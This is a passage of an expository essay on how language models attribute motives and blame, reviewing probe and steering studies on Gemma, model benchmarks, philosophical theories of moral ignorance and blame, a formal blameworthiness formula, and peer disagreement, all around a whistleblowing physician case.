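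The researchers then gave Gemma the whistleblowing case with one of the twelve statements, and stopped just before it produced its answer. At that point they took two measurements. The *internal reading* was the probe's result. The *stated rating* was the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to each:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{6} k\,p_k$$

The two measurements are in different units, so Wu and Shi converted both with the same formula:

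$$\text{index} = \frac{x - x_0}{x_1 - x_0}$$

Here $x$ is the measurement for the whistleblowing case, $x_1$ is its average for the everyday texts that state the motive, and $x_0$ is its average for those that state the opposite motive. They treated duty and intent to harm as opposites, and likewise concern for others and self-interest. If the model's duty ratings averaged 5 for texts that state duty and 2 for texts that state intent to harm, a duty rating of 4 for Dr Bauer would have an index of about 0.67. They converted the probe's readings the same way, so an index of 1 always means that the measurement equals its average for texts that state the motive.

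| Motive | Report to hospital: internal | Report to hospital: stated | Report to authorities: internal | Report to authorities: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Self-interest and intent to harm were low in both Gemma's stated ratings and its internal readings, so the stated ratings do not seem to conceal a harsher judgment. Duty and concern for others were much higher in the stated ratings. The duty ratings went above 1, meaning that Gemma rated duty higher for a whistleblower whose reasons were not given than for people described as having acted out of duty.

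Wu and Shi registered their hypotheses and analysis before the main run, which makes it less likely that they chose a favourable comparison afterwards. But a small amount of hiding is hard to rule out for intent to harm, because the stated ratings were slightly below the internal readings and both differences lie at the very edge of their 95 percent intervals.

### What the probes could miss

A low internal reading means little if the probe can't detect the motive. The probe for intent to harm did detect it when the text stated it. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When they only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment, the internal reading rose by 0.24 and the stated rating by 0.20.

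The probe for self-interest did worse. When the researchers added a sentence about Dr Bauer and Dr Schmitt competing for the same position, the model's stated rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. The model had evidently used information that the probe didn't pick up, so it may represent self-interest more strongly than the readings suggest.

The same problem could exaggerate the gap in concern for others, since a sentence about patients at risk raised the stated rating by 0.27 but the internal reading by only 0.13. The duty probe responded more than the rating did to a hint about professional duty, although the rating had little room to rise. The evidence that Gemma overstates duty therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it overstates concern.

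Gemma rated the silent physician lower than people did on all four motives, including duty (by 0.37 points) and concern for others (by 0.85). GPT-4o did the same in the earlier study. Gemma's stated duty rating for the silent physician (−0.28) was also lower than its internal reading (0.10). Reporting to the hospital instead of staying silent raised the internal duty reading by 0.59 but the stated rating by 1.46, so Gemma's answers exaggerated the difference in duty between the two physicians.

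### When the model explains in its own words

Rating scales suggest motives that a respondent might not have thought of. Wu and Shi therefore also used written explanations from 201 people of why Stephan, the insurance employee, had either reported his colleagues' misleading advice or kept quiet about it. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

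Depending on the version, between 8.5 and 16.3 percent of people mentioned a desire to harm, embarrass or take revenge on the colleagues as a motive. Only 0 to 1 percent of Gemma's answers did. But when the researchers added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, between 55 and 93 percent of its answers mentioned such a motive, so the model could readily attribute one when the text supported it.

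To check whether any extra sentence would have the same effect, Wu and Shi also tried one about Stephan moving his favourite armchair closer to a window. The share of answers with a harmful motive stayed between 0 and 7 percent, but the sentence had a large effect on the other motives. The share mentioning duty rose from 35 to 72 percent when Stephan reported internally and fell from 35 to 9 percent when he reported to the authorities. The shares for duty are clearly unstable, so it would be unwise to conclude much from them.

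The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven, because the researchers cut off the model's answers after one sentence. An answer can mention several motives, so people may have had more room to mention a harmful one. The cutoff probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Gemma hardly ever mentioned a harmful motive without a prompt.

In people's answers, 53 percent attributed Stephan's silence partly to concern for others, compared with 13 percent of the model's answers. All of the model's answers mentioned self-interest, which was also the most common motive in people's answers. The difference matters for recognising loyalty, because an observer that relied on the model's explanations would often overlook the possibility that an employee had kept quiet for someone else's sake.

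### Newer models and steering

Wu and Shi also collected ratings from four Claude models in October 2026: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four rated whistleblowers' concern for others higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points. They also rated self-interest and intent to harm lower, although some of these differences were small. Their ratings of duty were within 0.4 points of people's for reports to the hospital or the authorities, and higher than people's for reports to the newspaper. Much newer models therefore still rate whistleblowers favourably. But Wu and Shi could not examine Claude's activations, so they don't know whether its ratings have the same internal causes as Gemma's.

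In a further experiment on Gemma, they tried *steering*, changing a model's activations while it runs. For each motive, they took the average activations for texts that state it and subtracted the average for texts that state its opposite. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations just before it answered. A multiple of 1 adds the whole difference.

No single adjustment reproduced the human ratings. Steering towards intent to harm at a strength of 0.88 raised that rating to the human average and brought self-interest close to it, but also raised the rating for concern for others, which was already too high. Duty was harder to correct. Steering away from it had little effect up to 0.8, and then the rating fell steeply, from 0.26 points above the human average to 0.80 below it at a strength of 1. At the strength where the duty rating matched the human average,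 concern for others was 0.81 points too low.

The experiment shows that changing these activations can change the model's answers about motives, but not that the model normally uses the information the probes detect. In an earlier test, Wu and Shi steered with the weights of the intent-to-harm probe. This barely changed the rating until the steering was so strong that the model stopped answering with a number.

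Wu and Shi argue that overstated virtue and missing malice need different remedies. Adjusting a model's answers to match human data could correct the overstatement, but it would not help the model detect malice it had missed. The effect of the grudge suggests that an observer could take the simpler step of giving the model the history between the people involved as well as the act.

### People can be wrong about motives too

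So far, "overstated" and "missing" have meant different from people's ratings or from the model's own internal reading, neither of which shows why a real physician acted. Dungan and colleagues describe the evidence on whistleblowers' motives as mixed. By one estimate they cite, whistleblowers may seek some personal benefit in nearly half of all cases, and several studies found that rewards made people much more likely to report. But their own survey linked reporting to concern for people outside the organisation. The human raters could therefore be right to suspect self-interest, while still underestimating whistleblowers' concern for others, as the models' readings suggest.

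Human ratings are the right standard for predicting what the public will think of a whistleblower, but they are only another set of guesses about why she acted. The studies are also very narrow. The ratings all concern one case of hospital fraud, the written explanations concern a similar case in insurance, and the internal readings come from one model.

Wu and Shi point out that the favourable view of whistleblowers resembles models' tendency to predict more rational choices than people make. But Gemma and GPT-4o rated the silent physician harshly, which is a reason not to conclude that models idealise everyone.

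### From responsibility to consequences

Motives are only part of what people consider when they hold someone responsible. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The platoon leader picks the one where he knows people are working, and a soldier who also knows this carries out the order. The models had to rate each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or absent.

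The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as two human experts 58 percent of the time. The researchers kept only the questions on which both experts agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. But two experts are a narrow standard, and a model that answers "medium" when they say "high" is marked wrong even if it ranks the people involved correctly.

Yu and colleagues also used linear probes, in five small open models, to look for five factors that affect human judgments:

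- whether the person acted deliberately
- whether she acted freely
- whether she knew, or should have known, what would happen
- whether she could have prevented it
- whether she had a duty to prevent it

Deliberate action and duty were the easiest to detect. Steering the models along these two factors also had the most consistent effect on their judgments, raising or lowering responsibility and blame in the direction that theories of human judgment predict. The results for foreknowledge and freedom varied more between models. That could be a problem when models judge the physician who misread the bills and the one whose colleague threatened her, because knowledge and freedom distinguish their cases.

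None of the five factors records whether the person *believed* she was doing wrong. The loyal physician and the frightened one both chose silence deliberately, knew about the fraud and could have reported it. An observer who thinks physicians have a duty to report would rate both the same on all five factors.

A model can also agree with people about responsibility but disagree about what should follow. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, some of them both with and without extended reasoning, on cases in which two patients need the same kidney. One patient has no history of harmful behaviour. The other may have contributed to the illness, for example by drinking heavily, smoking or taking drugs. On a five-point scale, the models rated this patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, compared with 4.42 for people.

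When asked who should receive the kidney, 67.6 percent of people chose the patient with no harmful history. Models that reasoned before answering chose that patient only 9.4 percent of the time, and other models 24.7 percent. Most models preferred to decide at random. Models also agreed more strongly than people that deciding based on the patient's behaviour would be unfair (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). In their written reasoning, models usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then set it aside on grounds of fairness.

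Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the human answer is correct, and many people would find a random choice defensible. But the gap could mislead anyone who used a model's judgment of responsibility to predict its recommendation. A similar gap might appear in the case of the silent physician, since a model could agree that she was responsible for her silence and still oppose any penalty. Nobody has tested this, and refusing someone a kidney is far more serious than a reprimand, so the result may not carry over.

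What the patient could have known also affected the models' ratings much more than people's. People gave similar ratings whether or not the patient had access to information about the health risks, but nearly all the models assigned much less responsibility and fault to a patient without access. Their ratings were similarly lenient for patients who had received false information, whether from a person or an AI agent. A model might therefore assign less blame than most people would to the physician who thought the bills were honest, especially if her colleague had lied to her about them.

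## Who deserves more blame, the person who knows better or the one who disagrees?

Ignorance of the facts is a familiar excuse. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee because she thinks it is sugar. If Anne had no reason to suspect the powder, hardly anyone would blame her. The physician who misread her colleague's bills has the same excuse. The loyal physician knew about the fraud, so she doesn't have that excuse, but she could say she sincerely thought silence was right. If sincere moral error is an excuse too, the frightened physician, who acted against her own view, deserves more blame than the loyal one.

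### Why almost nobody may deserve blame

The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that sincere moral error is an excuse, and that it covers far more people than we usually think. Their argument has six steps:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. People don't choose their beliefs directly. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for something she did or failed to do earlier, such as not reading a warning.
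3. The same test applies to that earlier failing. If she didn't know at the time that it was wrong, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for *that* ignorance, and so on.
4. The chain can end only in something she did while knowing that, all things considered, she shouldn't.
5. Ignorance of morality works in the same way as ignorance of facts.
6. So a person deserves blame only if she acted from weakness of will, or if her act results from an earlier one that did.

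Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, quotes Rosen's line, "Our first sin must be a knowing sin". Zimmerman (2022) defends much the same conclusion at book length.

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, starts with the example of Ed, who walks onto private land without knowing it. Ed is to blame if he carelessly missed the signs. But if there were no signs, he isn't to blame, even though he could have looked up the boundary in the municipal records, and even if someone has slipped a map of it into his backpack without telling him. Morality requires only the precautions that an ordinarily prudent person would take.

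Rosen then applies this standard to moral beliefs. A Sumerian lord buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody has ever objected to slavery. An American father in 1952 saves for his sons' education but not for his daughters', as everyone he respects would do. Rosen thinks both men act wrongly but are not to blame, because seeing the wrong would have taken exceptional moral insight. When the father understands what he did, he should feel something like the regret of a careful driver who has hit a pedestrian.

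Even indifference may be an excuse. In Rosen's example, a woman named Bonnie steals a taxi from a parent standing in the rain with two children, and later says she knew it was wrong but didn't care. Rosen interprets this as ignorance of how much other people's rights matter. To show that such ignorance can be innocent, he adds that a virus has rewired Bonnie's brain, and that she has since thought hard about her new outlook and can defend it well. By this reasoning, the indifferent physician, like the loyal one, may have an excuse. Of the physicians who knew about the fraud and were free to report it, only the frightened one is clearly a candidate for blame.

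Rosen also concludes that because weakness of will is hard to establish, it is almost never reasonable to be confident that a particular person is to blame. This has some support, since weakness and disagreement are difficult to tell apart by conduct. But private regret and costly efforts to bind oneself can be good evidence of weakness, and people often know when they are acting against their own judgment. In *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, Robison (2018) grants that all blame begins with weakness of will but rejects Rosen's conclusion that we can almost never be confident whom to blame.

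### Blame for caring too little

Some replies accept most of the argument but try to limit the cases it covers. Harman describes Alice, who thinks there is an even chance that the powder she is putting in Bob's coffee is cyanide. Alice doesn't know that it is poison, but she is obviously to blame. At most, Anne is excused by her false belief that the powder is harmless, so a physician who keeps quiet while unsure whether silence is wrong has no such excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses other philosophers, who say that a wrongdoer need not be thinking about the wrongness of her act at the time to be blameworthy. If this were required, people could avoid blame simply by putting their duties out of their minds.

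FitzPatrick (2008) argues in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that the chain of blame can also end in a vice. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who wrongly thinks his methods are acceptable. Potter had every opportunity to learn better, but failed because he was arrogant, lazy and dogmatic. Neil Levy replies that Potter thinks he gives other views all the attention they deserve, so from his own point of view he has no reason to change. Harman objects instead that many people reach false moral views without any such vice. She imagines a businessman whose brother calls his practices ruthless. This troubles him, so he discusses it at length with his brother and others, but he still concludes that he is doing nothing wrong.

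Harman thinks that even this man is to blame. In her view, people have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions, and they can fail in that duty even after thinking carefully. To explain why, she draws on Nomy Arpaly's theory that an act is blameworthy when it results from caring too little about what matters morally. The relevant concern is for things such as other people's suffering, rather than for "being moral". A slaveholder's treatment of his slaves shows a lack of concern for them, whereas Anne's mistake shows no lack of concern for Bill.

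Harman's best objection is to step 5. Anne doesn't know any fact that makes her act wrong. The slaveholder knows that he is confining people and forcing them to work, and the only thing he doesn't know is that this is wrong. So Anne's innocence is not evidence that he is innocent, and anyone who thinks moral ignorance excuses people needs a separate argument. This seems right, although Harman admits she has no independent argument for her own theory either.

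Talbert supports this conclusion by considering the victim. In the film, Potter keeps \$8,000 that belongs to George Bailey's business, hoping to ruin him. George can reasonably resent Potter for hurting him on purpose, even if Potter thinks he was entitled to do it. Talbert grants that it may be unreasonable to expect Potter to know better. Critics reply that, if so, it is unfair to blame Potter.

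The two sides would judge the physicians quite differently:

| Why she stayed silent | Zimmerman and Rosen | Harman and Arpaly |
|---|---|---|
| She puts loyalty first | Not to blame, unless her view results from an earlier wrong that she did knowingly | To blame, if her view shows too little concern for the people the fraud harms |
| She thought the bills were honest | Not to blame, unless she was knowingly careless | Not to blame, unless she was careless |
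| She was afraid | To blame | To blame only as far as her silence shows too little concern |
| She does not care | Probably not to blame | To blame, probably more than the others |

For Harman and Arpaly, the loyal physician could deserve more blame than the frightened one, who may care a great deal about the victims. That verdict holds only if loyalty matters less than stopping the fraud, so an observer can't be more confident that the loyal physician is to blame than that she is wrong.

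The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute to two ideas of responsibility. The first depends on whether a person had a fair chance to avoid doing wrong, and the second on what her act reveals about her. Both may be useful to a machine. An observer recommending a penalty should probably consider whether the physician could have been expected to do better. If it is deciding whether to trust her with the hospital's accounts, it needs to identify what she cares about, whether or not that is her fault.

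### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known test of these theories is a scene in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, which is set in the American South before the Civil War. Huck, who is 13 or 14, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is a kind of theft from Jim's owner. His conscience torments him, so he sets out in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He goes back to the raft feeling that he has done wrong out of weakness.

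Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, interprets the scene as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She argues that Huck protects Jim because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he has never put this into words. In her view, he therefore deserves praise, even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

Zimmerman takes the opposite view, that Huck is to blame because he did what he believed was wrong. Rosen's argument doesn't lead to this conclusion, since it is about people who act wrongly and Huck acted rightly. Paulina Sliwa takes a middle position. She thinks people deserve praise only for doing the right thing intentionally, which Huck can't do because he doesn't know what the right thing is.

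Huck hardly seems to deserve blame for protecting Jim, which counts against Zimmerman's claim that acting against one's moral beliefs is enough for blame. It is less clear that Arpaly's theory explains why Huck deserves praise. *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (Harman 2007) compares two women who each give Annabelle a cookie to make her happy. Olivia is simply being kind, while Trudy is obsessed with Annabelle and would have hurt other people to please her. Both respond to a fact that makes the act right, but only Olivia seems to deserve praise. But if praise required responding to *every* fact that makes an act right, nobody, including Huck, would deserve it.

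Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, doubts that Huck ever sees Jim as a person. When Jim says that he might have someone steal his children out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them. Near the end of the novel, Jim is held captive on a farm. He would be easy to free, but Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer stage an elaborate escape that lasts three weeks. They fill Jim's cabin with rats and snakes, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which damages his teeth. Huck shows no remorse. Arpaly's point could still hold for a boy who had the concern she attributes to Huck. But if Clarke is right, an observer who infers what someone cares about from one admirable act can get it wrong.

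### Permission to do less than the best

The physician who thinks reporting goes beyond her duty needs no excuse if she is right. Most people accept that some acts are supererogatory, or better than duty requires. Giving a kidney to a stranger, for example, is very good, but people who don't do it have done nothing wrong. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Bob, who could save Tom only by giving up his own life. If Bob does nothing and Tom dies, we don't usually blame Bob.

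An observer could represent such permissions by letting people count their own losses more than once. Suppose a report would spare other people 100 points of harm, and the physician may count her own losses three times. If she would lose 20 points by reporting, the loss counts as 60, so she has a duty to report. If she would lose 50, the loss counts as 150, and she may stay silent, even though reporting would still do more good than harm. The choice of multiplier is itself a moral judgment, and the observer and the physician may disagree about it.

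Without some rule of this kind, an observer would find fault almost everywhere. Someone who spends the evening watching television could have visited a lonely neighbour. She would probably agree that the visit would have been kinder, yet she feels no guilt and has no reason to. An observer that treats every lesser act as wrong, as Cointe and colleagues' program does, would have to conclude that she has bad values or a weak will, and it would make the same mistake about most people on most evenings. It would also predict her behaviour badly, because it would expect her to neglect duties, such as feeding her children, as readily as she skips optional kindnesses.

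People are also allowed to do less than their best when they think about morality. In Rosen's view, nobody has to reconsider the foundations of ethics before every decision, and the insight that the father of 1952 lacked was more than morality required of him.

### How people assign blame

The *path model of blame*, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published in 2014, describes how people assign blame in practice. People first consider whether someone caused a harm and then whether she did so intentionally. If she did, the amount of blame depends on her reasons. If she didn't, it depends on whether she had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether she was able to.

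The physician who misread the bills is on the second path, so her blame depends on whether she should have checked them and could have understood them. The loyal physician and the frightened one are both on the first path because they chose to keep quiet. The model distinguishes them by their reasons, an advantage over the five factors that Yu and colleagues looked for in language models. But the observer still has to decide whether loyalty or fear is the better reason for silence.

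Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested part of the model with 199 Americans who acted as jurors. Each judged two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to a harm, such as a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. The factors in the model reliably predicted how jurors ranked the fault of the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. All the harms were unintentional, so the researchers left reasons out of the test, and the study can't show how people weigh loyalty against fear.

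In the same study, 36 percent of the jurors at first gave the AI system some of the fault. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't bear fault under American law, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, the AI's share went to the victim or the user. How much blame a person gets can therefore depend on who else can be blamed.

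### The degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper turns some of these ideas into a formula. It measures how much an agent is to blame for a bad outcome $\varphi$ after doing $a$ when she could have done $a'$. The first part is how much more likely her action made the outcome:

$$\delta = \max\bigl(0,\; P(\varphi \mid a) - P(\varphi \mid a')\bigr)$$

The second part reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost her more. If $c$ is the cost of each action to the agent,

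$$\text{blame} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max\bigl(c(a') - c(a),\, 0\bigr)}{N}$$

The number $N$ has to be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger it is, the less her costs excuse her. Her overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative. (The paper's comments on the formula once reverse the two costs, but the definition, given here, is the version that fits its examples.)

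Suppose the physician loses nothing by staying silent, but silence leaves a 95 percent chance that the fraud continues. A signed report would reduce this to 35 percent, and an anonymous one, which is harder to follow up, to 55 percent.

| Alternative to silence | $\delta$ | Cost to her | Blame if $N = 100$ | Blame if $N = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report | 0.60 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Anonymous report | 0.40 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

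If $N$ is 100, her blameworthiness is 0.42, because she could have signed a report. If $N$ is 40, it is 0.35, because she could at least have sent an anonymous one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the choice of $N$ somewhat subjective.

Since $N$ is larger than every cost, the discount never reaches 100 percent, and even Bob keeps a little of the blame for not dying in Tom's place. To treat such an omission as permitted, an observer would have to add a threshold or a rule like the multiplier above. The paper's definition of praise is closer to the usual idea of supererogation. It compares an act with a default, such as doing nothing, and gives more credit for a costly act.

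Blame can be calculated from probabilities other than the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug and sincerely thought it was safe. They would judge this doctor by the probabilities that someone who had read the warnings would have used. Similarly, the physician who misread the bills would get a blame score of zero based on her own beliefs, but could get a much higher one based on a careful reader's.

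The physician's blame also depends on what she believes others will do. If she is nearly certain that someone else will report the fraud, she expects her silence to make little difference, and her blame score is close to zero. Everyone in her department could reason this way, and the fraud would continue with each of them bearing almost no blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem with fishermen who together exhaust a fishery, and suggest also assessing the group as if it were a single agent.

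### What the formula leaves out

Suppose the loyal physician and the frightened one have the same beliefs about the fraud and about what a signed report would achieve, and that there is no anonymous reporting line. Their blame scores can then differ only if the cost of reporting differs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow emotional costs, so a report might cost the frightened physician 30 and the calmer, loyal one 10. With $N$ at 100, the frightened physician's blame score is 0.42 and the loyal one's is 0.54.

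This reverses Rosen's ranking, but only because fear counts as a cost. The formula has no term for whether either physician thinks silence is wrong. If the observer also counted the pain of betraying a colleague as a cost, the loyal physician's score would fall, and the ranking might change again.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention has a similar gap. Under their definition, an agent intends an action only if no alternative has higher expected utility. If utility represents the frightened physician's own judgment, her silence counts as unintended, like an accident. Including her fear in the utility would avoid this, but would again hide her judgment that she ought to report.

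An observer could distinguish the two physicians by using a number for how firmly each believed that silence was wrong, such as 0.9 for the frightened physician and 0.1 for the loyal one. An observer based on Rosen's view might multiply the scores by these numbers, giving about 0.38 and 0.05. It would still have to add any blame for becoming ignorant. Goodrich defends the view that people who are to blame for their ignorance are also at least partly to blame for what they do because of it, which would suit a graded score. An observer based on Arpaly's view would instead need to estimate how much each physician cared about the people the fraud harmed, which is harder because fear can hide real concern.

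### Grades of fault in criminal law

In criminal law, the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US states, has four grades of fault. The examples assume that the physician has a legal duty to report, because the law rarely punishes people for doing nothing unless they had a duty to act.

| Grade | Her state of mind about the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
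| Purpose | She wants it to happen | She gets a share of the money and keeps quiet so that the fraud will go on |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain that it will happen | She knows the bills are false and that silence will let the fraud continue |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it | She suspects fraud and decides not to look |
| Negligence | She is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | She overlooks signs that a careful doctor would have noticed |

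Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the difference between the first two grades with Louis, who plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus while Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would still plant the bomb if it couldn't harm Sibella, but not if it couldn't harm Rufus. He therefore intends only Rufus's death, even if he is certain that both will die. By the same test, neither the loyal physician nor the frightened one intends the fraud to continue, so they receive the same grade, knowledge.

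None of the four grades depends on whether the offender agrees with the rule she broke, and ignorance of the law is usually no defence. In this respect, criminal law is closer to Harman than to Rosen. Rosen points to one exception, the traditional insanity tests, which may excuse a defendant whose mental illness kept him from knowing that his act was wrong.

Negligence is a problem for both theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. An unexpected dispute there takes hours, she forgets about the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She didn't act against her judgment, and she cares about the dog, so neither Rosen nor Arpaly can easily blame her. Many people still do. In a 2019 study of similar cases, Samuel Murray and colleagues found that people's judgments depended mainly on whether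 the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much she seemed to care.

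## Should another agent's dissent change the machine's own moral view?

If Harman is right about blame, the loyal physician is at fault only if loyalty matters less than stopping the fraud. The observer believes loyalty matters less, but could be wrong. When a thoughtful doctor who knows all the facts disagrees with the observer's rule, the observer has to decide whether to become less sure of it.

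Philosophers study this problem as *peer disagreement*, where a peer is someone equally likely to be right about the question. Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, describes two friends who have split restaurant bills in their heads for years. When they disagreed, a calculator showed each to be right equally often. Now one gets \$43 and the other \$45. Christensen thinks that each should become much less confident, even the one who is right. He contrasts this with a school music contest, where a listener is convinced that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man in the next seat disagrees, but he is Aksel's father. The listener can discount the father's opinion without relying on his own view of who played better. The diner who says "It's \$43, so she must have made the mistake" assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

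### The case for giving equal weight

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the *equal weight view*. On this view, someone who discovers that he disagrees with another person should estimate his chance of being right as he would have before working through the question, had he known that they would disagree in these circumstances. With a peer, that chance is 50 percent.

In his main argument, Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and have no reason to think either is the better judge. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them remains 70 percent confident that he is right. After enough disagreements, he would have to conclude that he is the better judge, although nobody has told him who won a single race. Elga calls this absurd, and it seems to be. A machine that worked this way could become more and more certain of its moral judgment just by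 meeting people who disagree with it.

### The case for the original reasons

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and one ends up 80 percent confident of a hypothesis and the other 20 percent. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50 percent. But if the evidence supports 20 percent, the peer who judged it correctly has to move as far as the one who misjudged it. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30 percent, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70 and 90 percent. They compare notes and settle on 80 percent, which on the equal weight view is now the reasonable opinion.

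Kelly had earlier doubted that a peer's opinion should matter to someone who already has all the peer's evidence. He changed his mind, and explains why using the example of a mathematician who has found a valid proof. One colleague after another independently calls it unsound. The colleagues are wrong, but the mathematician should still become less sure, because people can't always tell when they have reasoned well. Kelly now holds that the evidence and the opinions both count, and that their relative weight depends on the case. Many independent opinions can outweigh the evidence. But if a friend says each person at a dinner owes \$450, more than the whole bill, the evidence outweighs the friend's opinion.

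Kelly seems right that good reasons shouldn't lose all their force when someone rejects them. But his view is harder for an observer to apply, since it may not know whether it is the one who reasoned well. It can at least ask the loyal physician for her reasons, which may include something it has overlooked. The equal weight view also has a problem. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that many capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident of it. Elga and Kelly still agree on the main point for the observer, which is that dissent from a reliable person usually calls for at least some loss of confidence.

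### Who is a moral peer?

Ethics has no equivalent of the calculator that can show which of two diners is better at arithmetic, as Cosker-Rowland (2017) explains in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*. An observer might instead rate people by their views on related moral questions. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and have also disagreed about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion and need not give Beth's view equal weight.

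Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, agrees with Christensen that dissent counts only when there is some independent reason to trust the dissenter. The paper compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. One shares all your other moral views, one is your political opposite, and one is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about every moral question. The first should trouble you most, because your common ground gives you a reason to think her reliable. You have no such reason to trust the sociopath. If people instead had to yield whenever they couldn't prove themselves more reliable, they might have to give up all their beliefs when a stranger disagreed with them about everything.

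Cosker-Rowland replies to Elga that people who disagree about abortion usually agree that slavery and torture for fun are wrong, and that this may be enough common ground to make them peers. The loyal physician probably shares even more with the observer. She thinks fraud is wrong and patients matter, so her dissent should give the observer some doubt about its own view.

Rating people by agreement is also risky for a machine, because it comes close to the mistake in the horse races. The observer in Boissier and colleagues' simulated market scored every trader against the observer's own ethics. If it had used those scores to decide whose moral opinions to consider, it would have ignored everyone who disagreed with it. It would be safer for a machine to rate people by whether they know the facts, have a stake in the answer and respond to objections, and to use moral agreement only on questions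 that almost nobody disputes.

### Doubt without deference

*Moral deference*, adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, is different from becoming less confident in one's own view. People normally defer to weather forecasters, but many find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several explanations: there may be no moral knowledge to pass on, testimony may be unable to transmit it, or relying on testimony may damage a person's character or keep her from understanding why an act is wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simpler explanation, that moral deference seems suspicious because it is deference to an equal.

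On the other side, *Moral Deference* argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, which sometimes requires deferring to a moral expert. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, suggests a compromise. Deferring might almost always be the right choice for someone who can't easily find the answer alone, even though knowing it without deferring would have been better.

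Cosker-Rowland points out that the worry about understanding applies to adopting another person's view, not to losing confidence in one's own. A machine that merely copied the loyal physician's verdict would have no basis for applying it to the next case. If her dissent only lowered the machine's confidence in its own view, the machine would still have its own reasons and cause to re-examine them.

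### A worked example

The explanation of the physician's silence affects what the observer should believe about ethics. All the numbers in this example are invented. The observer is 0.8 confident that physicians have a duty to report fraud. Whether or not they have this duty, the physician has a 0.7 chance of judging the question correctly. If she concludes that there is no such duty, Bayes' rule lowers the observer's confidence to

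$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

If she concludes that there is a duty, its confidence rises to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.90$$

The loyal physician stays silent because she has thought it through and believes silence is right, so her silence is evidence against the rule. The frightened physician stays silent even though she thinks she ought to report, so once the observer knows this, it should become more confident in the rule.

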